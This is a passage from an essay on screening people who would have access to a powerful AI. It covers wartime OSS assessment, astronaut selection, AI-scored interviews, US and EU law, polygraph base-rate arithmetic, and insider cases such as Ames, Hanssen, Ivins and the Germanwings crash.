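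The staff rated ten qualities, including emotional stability, leadership and discretion. Mooney reports that they used about six tasks or tests for each quality, so that one poor performance would not decide the result, and that three observers usually had to agree on the rating.

The OSS assessment staff assessed 5,391 recruits at two stations, one of them in Washington, where the programme lasted a day. Superiors and colleagues later rated 1,187 of those who went overseas. These ratings mostly agreed only weakly with the original assessments, but the follow-up was too poor to show whether the assessments or the ratings were wrong. The staff's *Assessment of Men* (1948) openly describes the problems. Commanders overseas put 76 per cent of their ratings in the top two of five grades and 2 per cent in the bottom one. Some thought a man was emotionally stable because he was good company over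 a drink. Others filled in the forms for a whole unit in one sitting. The sample was also restricted in range, because it left out the recruits whom the staff had rejected.

The staff also had no record of how many recruits had failed before the programme started, and they accepted from the outset that "we would never know certainly whether we had been an asset or a liability". They often knew very little about the jobs, since a recruit's papers might describe his assignment in a word or two. An AI company can easily avoid both mistakes by writing down what each post involves and recording how people turn out before it changes how it selects them. It would be harder to check its judgement of the riskiest candidates, because a company that rejects them never learns whether it was right.

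In 1956 the telephone company AT&T adapted the method to find future managers, and other employers copied AT&T. The CIA tried AT&T's version in the 1970s, but Mooney records that two of its offices gave it up because it took too many managers away from their work to act as observers. Observing a few dozen AI operators would take far fewer people, so this objection is weaker in their case.

### Choosing astronauts

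Space agencies can be more selective than the wartime OSS. In 2025 NASA chose 10 astronaut candidates from more than 8,000 applicants. Its psychiatrists and psychologists first use interviews and tests to exclude anyone with a disorder that could endanger a crew. They then assess the remaining applicants for teamwork, emotional self-control and tolerance of long confinement. A brilliant test pilot with no disorder might still be rejected for needing to win every argument.

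Japan's space agency has tested some of these qualities directly by shutting astronaut finalists in an isolation chamber for about a week. The finalists did tedious jobs, such as folding large numbers of paper cranes, while observers watched whether their work or manners got worse.

Nobody has shown how well astronaut selection predicts conduct in space. Few people fly, all of them have passed the same screening, and serious misconduct in orbit is so rare that researchers have almost no cases to compare with screening results. Simulations offer some evidence. In *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement* (2014), Basner and colleagues followed six carefully selected men who spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. All six finished, but one reported symptoms of depression in most weeks, and two accounted for 85 per cent of the conflicts the crew reported. The organisers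 had picked a crew that could complete the mission, but its members still differed widely under strain. A study of six men can't support much more than that.

The agency can also correct mistakes in astronaut selection. It trains candidates for about two years before they can fly, watches them throughout, and can ground them. The people who run an AI company may have had no such trial period, and some founders have never faced a selection panel.

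### Letting an AI do the scoring

Employers increasingly use software to conduct interviews, score them or estimate a candidate's personality. Hickman and colleagues tested software that estimates personality in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (2022), using mock video interviews with 1,073 people. They trained some models to reproduce interviewers' judgements of each person's traits, and others to reproduce what people had said about themselves in questionnaires. The models trained on interviewers' judgements worked reasonably well on new groups of people, although the evidence for their reliability was mixed. There was little evidence that the models trained on questionnaires worked. The successful models predicted the impression a person makes on an interviewer, so they probably also reproduced some of the interviewers' mistakes.

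Language models can also conduct the interviews. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), Peters, Cerf and Matz had a chatbot built on GPT-4 talk with people and then estimate their Big Five traits. Its estimates correlated with the people's own questionnaire answers at 0.44 on average when it asked probing questions, and at 0.22 in more natural conversation. Current models are much stronger and may do better, but even one that perfectly reproduced people's scores on a conscientiousness questionnaire would predict performance only as weakly as the questionnaire does.

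*Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by Jabarian and Henkel, describes an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers assigned some applicants to a human interviewer and others to an AI voice agent, and human recruiters made the hiring decisions for both groups. Applicants who spoke to the AI received 12 per cent more job offers and were 17 per cent more likely to be in the job a month later. The most likely reason is that the AI covered the relevant topics more consistently, which is also the main advantage of a structured interview. The experiment did not measure honesty, and a month is too short to find out whom an employer can trust.

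Candidates who answer questions remotely can now also have a language model suggest answers. If an AI company relied on its own model to vet its staff, anyone who could tamper with the model could also tamper with the vetting.

### What the law allows

The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids US employers to give applicants a medical examination before making a job offer. After the offer, they may require one if they examine everyone entering the same kind of job. Once someone has started work, any examination must be job-related and necessary for the business. Federal agencies must follow the same standards under a separate law.

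A psychological test counts as medical if it helps identify a mental disorder. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that the MMPI was a medical examination, although the company said it had used the test only to measure the personality traits of staff seeking promotion. Integrity tests and ordinary personality questionnaires usually don't count as medical. An AI company could therefore hold a structured interview at any stage, but it would have to wait until after a job offer to give the MMPI. To send its engineers to a psychologist every year, as the Energy Department does with its weapons workers, it would have to show that their particular duties required it.

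Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidance extends the ban to job candidates. The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so a company may use AI with a camera to check whether an on-call engineer is falling asleep, but not whether she is becoming resentful. The ban does not cover inferences from text alone.

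The Act allows AI systems that filter or evaluate job applicants but classes them as high-risk. Their makers and users will have to manage risks, check data quality and ensure human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them until 2 December 2027. The Act exempts systems that governments use solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European spy agency may screen its recruits with tools that the Act forbids AI companies to use.

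## How many mistakes does screening for a rare danger produce?

A company that screens its staff for spies may be looking for one person in a thousand. Even an accurate test will then flag mostly harmless people, because they far outnumber the spies. The share of spies in the group is called the base rate, and it often affects the results more than the test's quality does. The polygraph, or lie detector, is a good example because American agencies have relied on it for decades and scientists have worked out how many mistakes to expect.

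### What a polygraph records

A polygraph records changes in a person's heart activity, breathing and sweating during questioning, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the main review of the evidence, points out that no bodily response is unique to lying. A truthful person who fears that the examiner won't believe her may react just as a liar would.

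Police usually ask about a known event. A question such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" is clear to both people and has one true answer. In security screening, the examiner knows of no particular offence, so he has to ask something general, such as whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An engineer who once complained to his wife about a project may not know whether the honest answer is yes. With job applicants, the examiner must also use past conduct, such as drug use, to guess whether someone will later do something quite different, such as spying.

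The committee estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies, all of which tested people about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. It measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more suspicious on the charts than a randomly chosen truthful person, so a coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The median in the laboratory data was 0.86, so the polygraph does better than chance. But most of the relevant studies were too weak to have qualified for funding from the main US research agencies, and volunteers in a mock crime have little to lose. The committee concluded that accuracy was probably lower in real investigations and almost certainly lower still in staff screening.

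### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

The committee then imagined an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. The committee assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the evidence supports. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002), a National Academies statement about the review, adds that the example assumes no spy tries to beat the test. The agency must also choose a threshold, which is how suspicious the charts must look before someone fails.

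| Expected result | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the strict threshold, the agency catches 8 spies but has to investigate 1,606 people, of whom only about 1 in 200 is a spy. With the lenient one, it has only 39 false positives (harmless people who fail), but 8 spies keep their jobs. The lenient test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but trusting everybody without a test would classify 99.9 per cent correctly.

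A more realistic polygraph, with an accuracy index of 0.80, does worse. The National Research Council calculated that an agency using it to catch 8 of the 10 spies would wrongly fail at least 3,616 loyal employees.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that someone is not a spy. At the lenient threshold, about 1 in 1,245 of those who pass are spies, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all employees. Real agencies seemed to prefer lenient thresholds. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department examinations, only 290 people, or 3 per cent, reacted significantly or revealed something of substance. Yet the committee found that many security officials thought a pass cleared someone of suspicion. Some real spies have passed, and an agency that relaxes its other precautions for people who pass could be less safe than it was before it used the polygraph.

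The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees.

### Bayes' formula

The same arithmetic applies to any test, including the personality and integrity tests that correlate only weakly with conduct. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of dangerous people the test flags, and *f* the share of harmless people it flags.

In a group of *N* people, *b* × *N* are dangerous, and the test flags *s* × *b* × *N* of them. The other (1 − *b*) × *N* people are harmless, and the test flags *f* × (1 − *b*) × *N* of those. To find the share of flagged people who are dangerous, divide the dangerous people flagged by everyone flagged. *N* cancels out, which leaves Bayes' formula:

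Share of flagged people who are dangerous = (*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

At the committee's strict threshold, *s* is 0.8, *b* is 0.001 and *f* is 0.16 (1,598 of 9,990 loyal employees). The formula gives 0.0008 ÷ 0.16064, or about 0.5 per cent.

Now suppose that police give the same test to a group of suspects, half of whom are guilty, so the base rate is 0.5. The share of those failing who are guilty rises to 83 per cent, though neither the machine nor the examiner has improved. A security chief who has seen the polygraph work in criminal cases therefore can't assume that it will work on his staff.

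Improving the test helps much less than raising the share of spies among the people tested. If the agency halved its false positive rate to 8 per cent, about 1 per cent of those who failed would be spies. If it kept the original test but gave it only to people it already had reason to suspect, and 1 in 10 of them was a spy, 36 per cent of those who failed would be spies.

### Five hundred people with access to a powerful AI

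Suppose that 500 people have access to a powerful AI and that 2 of them are dangerous. Nobody knows the real proportion at any AI company. Suppose also that the company has a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones, so it makes fewer false accusations than the polygraph does at the strict threshold.

On average the test flags 1.6 of the 2 dangerous people and 49.8 of the 498 harmless ones, so the company has about 51 suspects. Roughly 3 per cent of them, or 1 in 32, are dangerous. If the test has an 80 per cent chance of catching each dangerous person independently, it catches both 64 per cent of the time. In the other 36 per cent of cases, at least one of them passes and keeps access.

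The company could give its suspects another test with the same error rates. Suppose the two tests are independent, so that among harmless people, failing one doesn't make failing the other more likely, and the same is true among dangerous people. About 5 harmless suspects and 1.28 dangerous ones would remain, so about 1 in 5 would be dangerous. An investigator can look into these 6 or so people far more carefully than 51. But a dangerous person now has two chances to escape detection. The company catches 64 per cent of dangerous people instead of 80 per cent, and its chance of catching both dangerous people falls to 41 per cent.

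It could instead give both tests to all 500 people and suspect anyone who fails either. This would catch 96 per cent of dangerous people but also flag about 95 harmless ones, so only about 1 suspect in 50 would be dangerous.

In practice, two tests often share a weakness. A polygraph and a hostile interview may both detect anxiety, so a nervous but honest engineer is likely to fail both and a calm spy is likely to pass both. If half of the harmless people who failed the first test also fail the second, about 25 of them remain under suspicion. Even if the second test flags every dangerous person the first one caught, only about 6 per cent of the remaining suspects are dangerous, compared with 20 per cent when the tests were independent.

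A company should therefore combine different kinds of evidence, such as an interview and a record of which files someone copied, and have the people who judge that evidence work separately. The National Research Council warned that polygraph examiners who see one another's results will agree more often but will probably be less accurate. Its committee found no serious research on combining the polygraph with other screening methods, and no study that measured whether the polygraph adds anything to a background check.

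### When a company can afford false positives

Doctors accept many false positives when they screen for breast cancer. Most women with a worrying mammogram turn out to be healthy, but the test is fairly cheap and a biopsy can usually show whether a woman has cancer. Security officers have no equivalent of the biopsy. They can investigate an engineer for months, but if she is innocent, she can't easily prove that she has never passed on a secret.

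False positives also matter less when the employer has plenty of other candidates. NASA has so many applicants that it can turn away hundreds of people who would have made good astronauts and still fill its class. The National Research Council compared baggage screeners, whom an employer can replace quickly, with nuclear physicists, who are harder to replace and may have nowhere else to use their training. Rejecting an applicant also does less damage than removing an employee who already has critical skills and knows secrets.

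AI operators are probably closer to the physicists. If a company suspended all 51 suspects in the hypothetical case, it would lose a tenth of the people with access, perhaps including those who best understood the system's faults. Suspicion can also last for years. The CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers were in effect suspended for that long. A commission under William Webster, a former FBI director, said that this had "a devastating effect on morale". Good candidates may not apply if they expect the same treatment.

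The harm from false positives depends on what the company does when someone fails. If an investigator quietly checks the access logs of 51 people, the false positives may take up a few weeks of work. If the company suspends them and their colleagues find out, it may do lasting harm to about 50 innocent people. The committee advised agencies that use the polygraph at all to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate.

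A strict threshold makes it less likely that screening will miss an insider who could do great damage, but it also rejects more experts, who are scarce. Both concerns are serious for a powerful AI, so the company would do better to limit what any one person can do with it. The committee similarly welcomed any policy that made agencies rely less on screening.

### The defence of the polygraph

Defenders of the polygraph argue that it can be useful even if it is inaccurate, because people who expect a test may decide not to spy or not to apply for the job, and because people confess during the test. Security officials at several agencies told the committee that the polygraph revealed far more disqualifying conduct than background checks did.

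Brian O'Neill, who took about a dozen polygraphs in a 27-year CIA career, says in Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026) that when an examiner hinted that a chart looked odd, strong applicants volunteered things they had not planned to mention, such as an undeclared relationship or drug use decades earlier. These admissions didn't disqualify them but changed how far the agency trusted them. If that is typical, polygraph screening may penalise candid people for small faults while practised liars admit nothing.

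The National Research Council's committee thought that the polygraph probably deterred some people and drew out some confessions, but it found only anecdotes and indirect evidence for this. It found no evidence that people confess more readily when the polygraph works than when it is a fake they believe is real. A true confession is valuable however the examiner obtained it, but getting one this way depends on people believing that the machine works. A foreign intelligence service can teach its spies not to believe this, and may also teach them to control their breathing and other responses. The committee could not establish how well such countermeasures work.

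### Who may use it now

US agencies still use polygraphs to help decide who may see classified information or hold a sensitive post. ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence, sets out the rules in *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020). According to ClearanceJobs Blog's *ODNI Releases Revised SEAD-2 (Use of Polygraph)*, agencies can use a counterintelligence test, which covers matters such as espionage, or an extended test, which also covers personal conduct such as crime and drug use. They can also test someone about a specific concern.

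Cumming (2007), in *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, reported that the department stopped using polygraphs to screen applicants and staff without a specific cause in October 2006. The Congressional Research Service, which published the study, said that the number of employees covered by the programme fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500.

The Pentagon has instead moved toward more polygraph testing. In October 2025 the defense secretary's team proposed random polygraphs for more than 5,000 people, according to *Pete Hegseth's polygraph theater* (2026), a critical opinion piece in Salon. In August 2026 investigators tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which coordinates military plans, after news reports about munitions shortages in the war with Iran. Swan, Entous and Haberman, in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests*, reported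 that the investigators asked them whether they had given the press classified information or details of the shortages. People familiar with the inquiry, cited in Hindustan Times' *Lie detectors, 50 officials and a leak hunt*, said the tests also seemed intended to deter others.

Because the investigators were asking about known leaks, a person who failed was more likely to be guilty than in routine screening. If one of the 50 was the source, and the polygraph performed as well as it did in the committee's example at the strict threshold, about 1 in 11 of those who failed would be guilty. But a superior who orders such tests chooses whom to test and what to ask. He can use them to find a traitor or an honest subordinate who has embarrassed him, and they do not check his own conduct.

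The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally forbids private employers to require, request or suggest a lie detector test, or to use the results of one, according to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008). The ban also covers voice stress analysers and similar devices, so an AI company probably couldn't avoid it by having software judge its engineers' honesty from their voices. The Act exempts federal, state and local governments, and it lets the federal government test contractors' employees who do intelligence or counterintelligence work.

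Private employers may also use a polygraph, under strict conditions, to investigate an incident that has cost them money. If someone copied an AI company's model weights, the company might be able to ask an engineer who had access to the weights to take a test, provided it reasonably suspected him. He could refuse, or stop the test at any time.

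## Why have screened people still failed or betrayed their trust?

Official inquiries have reconstructed several cases in which screening missed someone who went on to do great harm. Four well-documented cases involve two American spies, a government scientist and an airline pilot. In each case, other people saw signs of trouble beforehand but kept quiet or told someone who did nothing.

### Aldrich Ames

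Aldrich Ames spent 31 years at the CIA and sold secrets to Moscow for the last nine of them. He betrayed almost every Soviet agent he knew of, and the Soviet Union executed several. The main public account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), which draws on more than 300 interviews by the CIA's inspector general.

When the CIA vetted Ames in 1962, there was almost nothing to find. He admitted that he and a friend had once taken a delivery bicycle while drunk, and his police and credit records showed nothing worse. By his own account, he first considered espionage 22 years later, when a divorce and a new household had put him in debt. He planned to take $50,000 from the KGB once, in return for information he thought worthless. The KGB paid him in May 1985. In June, without being asked, he handed over documents that identified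 more than ten important sources. He had carried them out of headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that nobody checked packages any more.

Aldrich Ames's drinking had worried people at the CIA for years before he began spying for the Soviet Union. Security officers wrote memos after he got drunk at two Christmas parties in the 1970s, but the memos apparently never reached his supervisors. In Mexico City he had a car accident and was too drunk to recognise the embassy officer who came to help. A supervisor there asked headquarters to assess him for alcohol abuse. The medical office, which had not seen his security file, gave him one counselling session. His next managers knew nothing about the problem when they put him in charge of counterintelligence for Soviet operations. In 1984 the CIA's counterintelligence staff advised moving him to a less sensitive post because he planned to marry a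 foreigner. The head of operations agreed, but nobody moved him.

After 1985 Ames's spending was just as visible. While he was posted to Rome, his phone bills reached $5,000 a month, and a security officer raised his drinking and spending with the senior CIA officer there. But colleagues believed his story that his wife came from a rich Colombian family. In November 1989 a colleague who knew this was false reported him. An investigator found that Ames had bought a house for $540,000 with no trace of a mortgage, and that the Treasury had records of three large cash transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course. Nobody took over, and when he came back he had to follow other leads.

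The same investigator had recently spent a year on another employee who was living far beyond a CIA salary, and the money turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance. That false alarm may have made Ames's story easier to believe. Ames had also passed a polygraph in 1986, after the examiner accepted his explanation for a suspicious reaction.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blasts CIA Over Ames Case* (1994), the senators accused the CIA of "gross negligence". That is a fair description of the stalled inquiry, but the earlier failures were more ordinary. Each manager knew of only a few incidents and found it easier to give Ames a decent rating and pass him on. When one division finally pushed him out in 1990, he got a post in the CIA's Counterintelligence Center, where he could read about American double agents.

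### Robert Hanssen

The FBI didn't have most of the checks that Ames had got past. Robert Hanssen joined it in 1976 and spied for Moscow, with long breaks, between 1979 and 2001. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) records that he never took a polygraph or filled in a detailed financial disclosure form. The FBI reinvestigated his background once in 25 years. Its investigators did not interview him or see his personnel file, security file or credit reports, and they spoke mainly to people he had named as references. They still found warning signs, but nobody resolved them.

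Hanssen had six children, went to mass every day and had no problem with drink, drugs or gambling, but he was persistently careless with secrets. In the early 1990s he broke into colleagues' computers, read sensitive files and then told managers he had been exposing a security flaw, and they believed him. Later, technicians found password-cracking software on his computer, and he said he had needed it to connect a colour printer. Neither his personnel file nor his security file mentioned the incident.

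In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, who was also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. He told a supervisor, who dismissed it. The two men later remembered the conversation very differently, but the inspector general concluded that the supervisor had heard enough to follow up. No rule required the supervisor to pass the information on, and there was no office to collect it.

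The FBI knew that somebody was betraying its operations but was convinced that the traitor worked for the CIA. It pursued an innocent CIA officer for years and never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees. Hanssen followed the hunt on the FBI's computer system, which he also searched for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. The system recorded searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after someone had made an allegation.

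After Ames's arrest, some FBI managers asked for random polygraphs, but the bureau's leaders refused, largely because they feared false positives. That worry was reasonable for polygraphs but would have been a poor reason to ignore the search records, because very few innocent employees would look up their own address and a spy's hiding place. Hanssen told the inspector general's team that financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other measure. His account of his own motives deserves some suspicion, but he had felt safe enough to deposit KGB cash in an account in his own name, a block from FBI headquarters.

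The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that even after his case, FBI supervisors were again slow to act when staff raised concerns about Leandro Aragoncillo, an analyst who was sending classified documents to opposition politicians in the Philippines.

### When do spies turn?

Neither man seems to have joined his agency to betray it, and defence research suggests this is typical. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) used public records to study 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences. When they began, 138 (66 per cent) held a security clearance, 62 (30 per cent) did not, and the status of the other nine was unknown. Ten of the 62 relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see, so the share who had passed a check at some point is higher than 66 per cent.

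People who already hold a clearance when they start spying may have planned to spy before they got it. Ana Montes trained with Cuban intelligence in 1985, and practiced taking polygraphs, before becoming the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba. Walter Kendall Myers took a State Department job after a Cuban officer had recruited him and told him to find work with access to secrets. The Washington Times (2008) reported that in an earlier Pentagon study, nine of the 11 most recent spies had clearances, but three of those nine had obtained them by hiding part of their past or using false identities or documents.

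Spies who deceived their screeners when they were hired appear to be a minority. More often, according to *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014), a trusted employee later falls into circumstances that make spying look reasonable. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) examined 150 cases, and History News Network reported that it favoured attention to cleared staff over an intensive focus on applicants. All these studies cover only spies whom the authorities caught and named. Agents who join with a plan and proper training may be harder to catch, so the studies may undercount them.

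Herbig's figures also show why no single warning sign is enough. Among the 67 people who began in 1990 or later, money was a motive for only 28 per cent, and 68 per cent were not paid. Sixty per cent volunteered. Of those who were recruited, 40 per cent were brought in by family or friends, who would probably not look like suspicious contacts.

### The critical path

The best-known account of how trusted employees come to betray their employer is the critical path, which the psychologists Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers set out in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2015. A person starts with a predisposition, such as a psychiatric condition, poor social skills or a history of breaking rules, and then comes under stress, perhaps from a divorce, debt or a missed promotion. The person then behaves in ways that worry others, and the organisation responds badly, either by ignoring the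 behaviour or by making the person's grievance worse.

Ames fits the pattern almost perfectly. He drank and broke rules, his divorce left him in debt, he failed to report meetings with Soviet officials, and his managers did nothing. The case of Edward Lee Howard, another CIA employee, shows that a harsh response can also be a mistake. The agency dismissed him abruptly in 1983 after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph. He already knew the details of its Moscow operations. Over the following year he grew more bitter, and he gave those details to the KGB. Hanssen fits the pattern less well. The inspector general thought that the insecurities and fascination with espionage he brought to the FBI probably mattered more than anything that happened to him there.

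The critical path is a poor predictor because researchers worked backwards from people who had already done harm. Many employees get divorced, drink too much and quarrel with a bad manager without betraying anyone. As with the polygraph, spies are so rare that most of the people who fit the pattern would be harmless even if every spy fit it, and some spies would not.

The account is more useful as a guide to when managers should offer help or reduce someone's access for a while. Both steps are minor enough to take for hundreds of harmless people, provided managers don't treat them as an accusation. The account also draws attention to the organisation's response, the only stage that managers fully control.

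### Continuous vetting

Until recently, many Americans with security clearances went five or ten years between background checks. Continuous vetting fills much of that gap with automated checks of government and commercial records, covering arrests, terrorism, credit, suspicious financial transactions, foreign travel and other public information. When a check raises an alert, an analyst confirms that it concerns the right person and matters for security. Officials can then investigate, help the person with the problem, or suspend the clearance.

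Continuous vetting is the central part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal vetting that began in 2018. The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders by late 2021, and agencies started adding people in less sensitive positions of public trust in 2024. The reform is still incomplete in 2026. Its new computer system, meant to handle a case from application to decision, was due in 2019, but by 2025 officials did not expect to finish it until 2027.

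Continuous vetting might have caught Ames early, since the Treasury had a record of a $13,000 cash deposit he made in 1985, the year he started spying. But he soon learned to keep his deposits under $10,000, the level at which banks had to report them. Hanssen kept up to $100,000 in a gym bag. External records don't show what someone does at work, so an agency also has to monitor its own computers.

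Even when clearance holders are continuously vetted, someone must act on the warning signs. Jack Teixeira, a young airman with a top secret clearance, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023, after the Pentagon had enrolled its clearance holders in continuous vetting. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need, and that some had deliberately not reported everything they knew.

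A superior can also bypass the system lawfully. On 20 January 2025, President Trump used his authority to order immediate top secret clearances, valid for up to six months, for White House staff whose background checks were incomplete. Continuous vetting has no mechanism for questioning such a decision.

### Bruce Ivins

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax infected 22 people and killed five. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* recounts that the Justice Department eventually identified the sender as Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory in Maryland. The FBI concluded that he had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

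Part of the FBI's evidence against Ivins was a genetic analysis linking the anthrax in the letters to a flask he kept. In February 2011, a National Research Council committee found that the FBI had overstated the strength of this link, and that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee did not clear Ivins, and the FBI replied that it had always relied on other evidence too, such as his late nights alone in the laboratory.

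A month later a second panel, mostly psychiatrists and authorised by a federal judge, reported on his mental health. Lawfare quotes its finding that his decades of mental problems should have disqualified him from holding a clearance or handling dangerous pathogens. KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011) reports that the panel also thought his psychiatric history added "considerable additional circumstantial evidence" of his guilt.

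The laboratory did not know this history because Ivins had left it off his medical forms and background investigators failed to pursue the clues he did give, according to CBS News' *Panel*. CBS News also reported that the Army gave him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the attacks, and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. He kept his access to the anthrax strain used in the letters until November 2007, when the FBI searched his house.

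The panel's conclusions about vetting are stronger than its conclusions about Ivins's guilt, because investigators should follow up clues whether or not the person later commits a crime. But the panel read his records knowing that the FBI had named him a murderer, and that knowledge can make any odd behaviour look sinister. The Hospitalist, a medical publication, warned that experts who assist law enforcement risk this kind of bias, and that readers might take Ivins's distasteful traits as proof. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that none of the panel's members believed that a bioterrorist profile exists.

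### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a 27-year-old co-pilot, waited for his captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and flew an Airbus into the French Alps. All 150 people on board died.

Lufthansa, his airline's parent company, had known about an earlier illness. According to the *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) from BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, Lufthansa's medical centre passed him as fit in April 2008. He was severely depressed from that August, and in April 2009 the centre delayed renewing his certificate to consult a specialist. In July 2009 he received a certificate that would become invalid if the depression returned, and doctors renewed it every year.

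He fell ill again in December 2014. The BEA found that he did not tell the doctors who certified pilots, and that none of the private doctors who treated him told the authorities. One of them suspected psychosis and referred him to a psychiatric hospital two weeks before the crash. CBS News reported in *Report on crash of Germanwings Flight 9525 released* that he had consulted dozens of doctors. Some had written notes declaring him unfit for work, but he did not give them to the airline, and only he could have done so.

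The doctors had reason to hesitate. German law strictly protects patients' privacy, and the BEA criticised the lack of clear guidance on when public safety outweighs it, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Airlines need new rules on mental health, Germanwings inquiry says* reported. Lubitz probably feared for his career, because the condition on his certificate meant that an honest report would ground him. He also had no insurance against the loss of income.

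### What people hide from screeners

A rule that removes people for illness also gives them a reason to hide it. The screeners then know least about those who most need help, and people who would have recovered with treatment may get worse without it.

An anonymous survey suggests that aviation doctors may be missing many cases of depression. In *Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts* (2016), Wu and colleagues at Harvard reported that 233 of 1,848 airline pilots, or 12.6 per cent, met the threshold for depression on a standard questionnaire. Seventy-five pilots, about 4 per cent, reported suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. The pilots were volunteers, and a questionnaire is not a diagnosis, so the true rate could be higher or lower. But if it is anywhere near 12 per cent, almost all depressed pilots fly safely. Grounding all of them would remove about an eighth of an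 airline's pilots and encourage the rest to lie about their mental health.

In 2022, Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 pilots. Fifty-six per cent said they had avoided medical care for fear of losing their certificates, and 27 per cent said they had misrepresented or withheld information on a health questionnaire.

The BEA's recommendations are in tension with each other. The Regulatory Review's *What Should Regulators Do About Pilot Depression?* (2016) describes proposals to make doctors report patients who may threaten public safety and to require medical follow-up. The BEA also wanted more flexible rules that would let some pilots keep flying during treatment, according to WFDD's *Year after fatal Germanwings crash new preventive measures suggested*. A duty to report might have stopped Lubitz, who did see doctors, but it might also keep other pilots from seeking treatment.

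The European Union mostly chose to make it safer for pilots to admit problems. Since February 2021 its rules have required airlines to assess pilots psychologically before they start flying for them, and to give every pilot access to a support programme. In most of these programmes a pilot can talk confidentially to a trained colleague, who helps with treatment and a return to work, and breaks confidence only if there is a serious danger. Deliberate crashes are too rare to show whether this prevents them. Airlines can at least judge whether pilots trust the programme by counting how many seek help and how many return to work.

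Engineers who work on a powerful AI could have the same fear. A company that wants them to report a breakdown or an approach from a stranger would have to protect their pay and, where possible, their chance to return to their jobs, as the Energy Department partly does for its nuclear workers.

### Bunn and Sagan's lessons

Nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan drew ten lessons from failures like these in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They warned organisations not to assume that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere. The FBI made this mistake in its long pursuit of a CIA officer. They also warned against relying on background checks, which would have found little against Ames in 1962, and against assuming that colleagues will recognise red flags and report them.

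Bunn and Sagan also warned that insiders know the security measures and how to get around them. Ames knew that nobody searched bags, and Hanssen could read the files of the team hunting him. Bunn and Sagan therefore advised against relying on any single protection. They also said that staff often ignore security rules, especially when following them is inconvenient, and that disgruntled employees are more dangerous than contented ones.

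The four cases are weaker evidence for the warning about conspiracies. Ames and Hanssen had foreign handlers but no partner inside their agencies. Lubitz acted alone, and so did Ivins, if the FBI was right. The two-person rule might have stopped some of what these men did, but it would be weaker against two insiders who trusted each other.

Most of this advice also assumes that someone higher up will listen. Hanssen's brother-in-law had a supervisor to tell, though the supervisor did nothing. An employee who found unexplained cash in the director's desk would have had a much harder time deciding whom to tell.

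## Does power attract or create dangerous leaders?

A director with unexplained cash in his desk may have been dishonest when the company hired him, or he may have become dishonest since. The claim that power and bad character go together can mean that dangerous people seek power, that institutions promote them, or that power changes whoever holds it. If dangerous people seek power, a company can screen applicants. If the company tends to promote dangerous people, it can change how it picks managers. But if power makes people dangerous, a candidate can honestly pass every test and become dangerous afterwards.

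Psychologists often study dangerous people through four dark traits. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and crave admiration. Machiavellians manipulate others and care little whether that is wrong. Psychopaths are bold, callous and impulsive, and feel little guilt. Sadists enjoy causing pain. The traits overlap, and people have each of them to different degrees. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) points out that many people flatter their superiors or enjoy a political opponent's mishap, but very few enjoy watching torture.

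### Who wants a government job?

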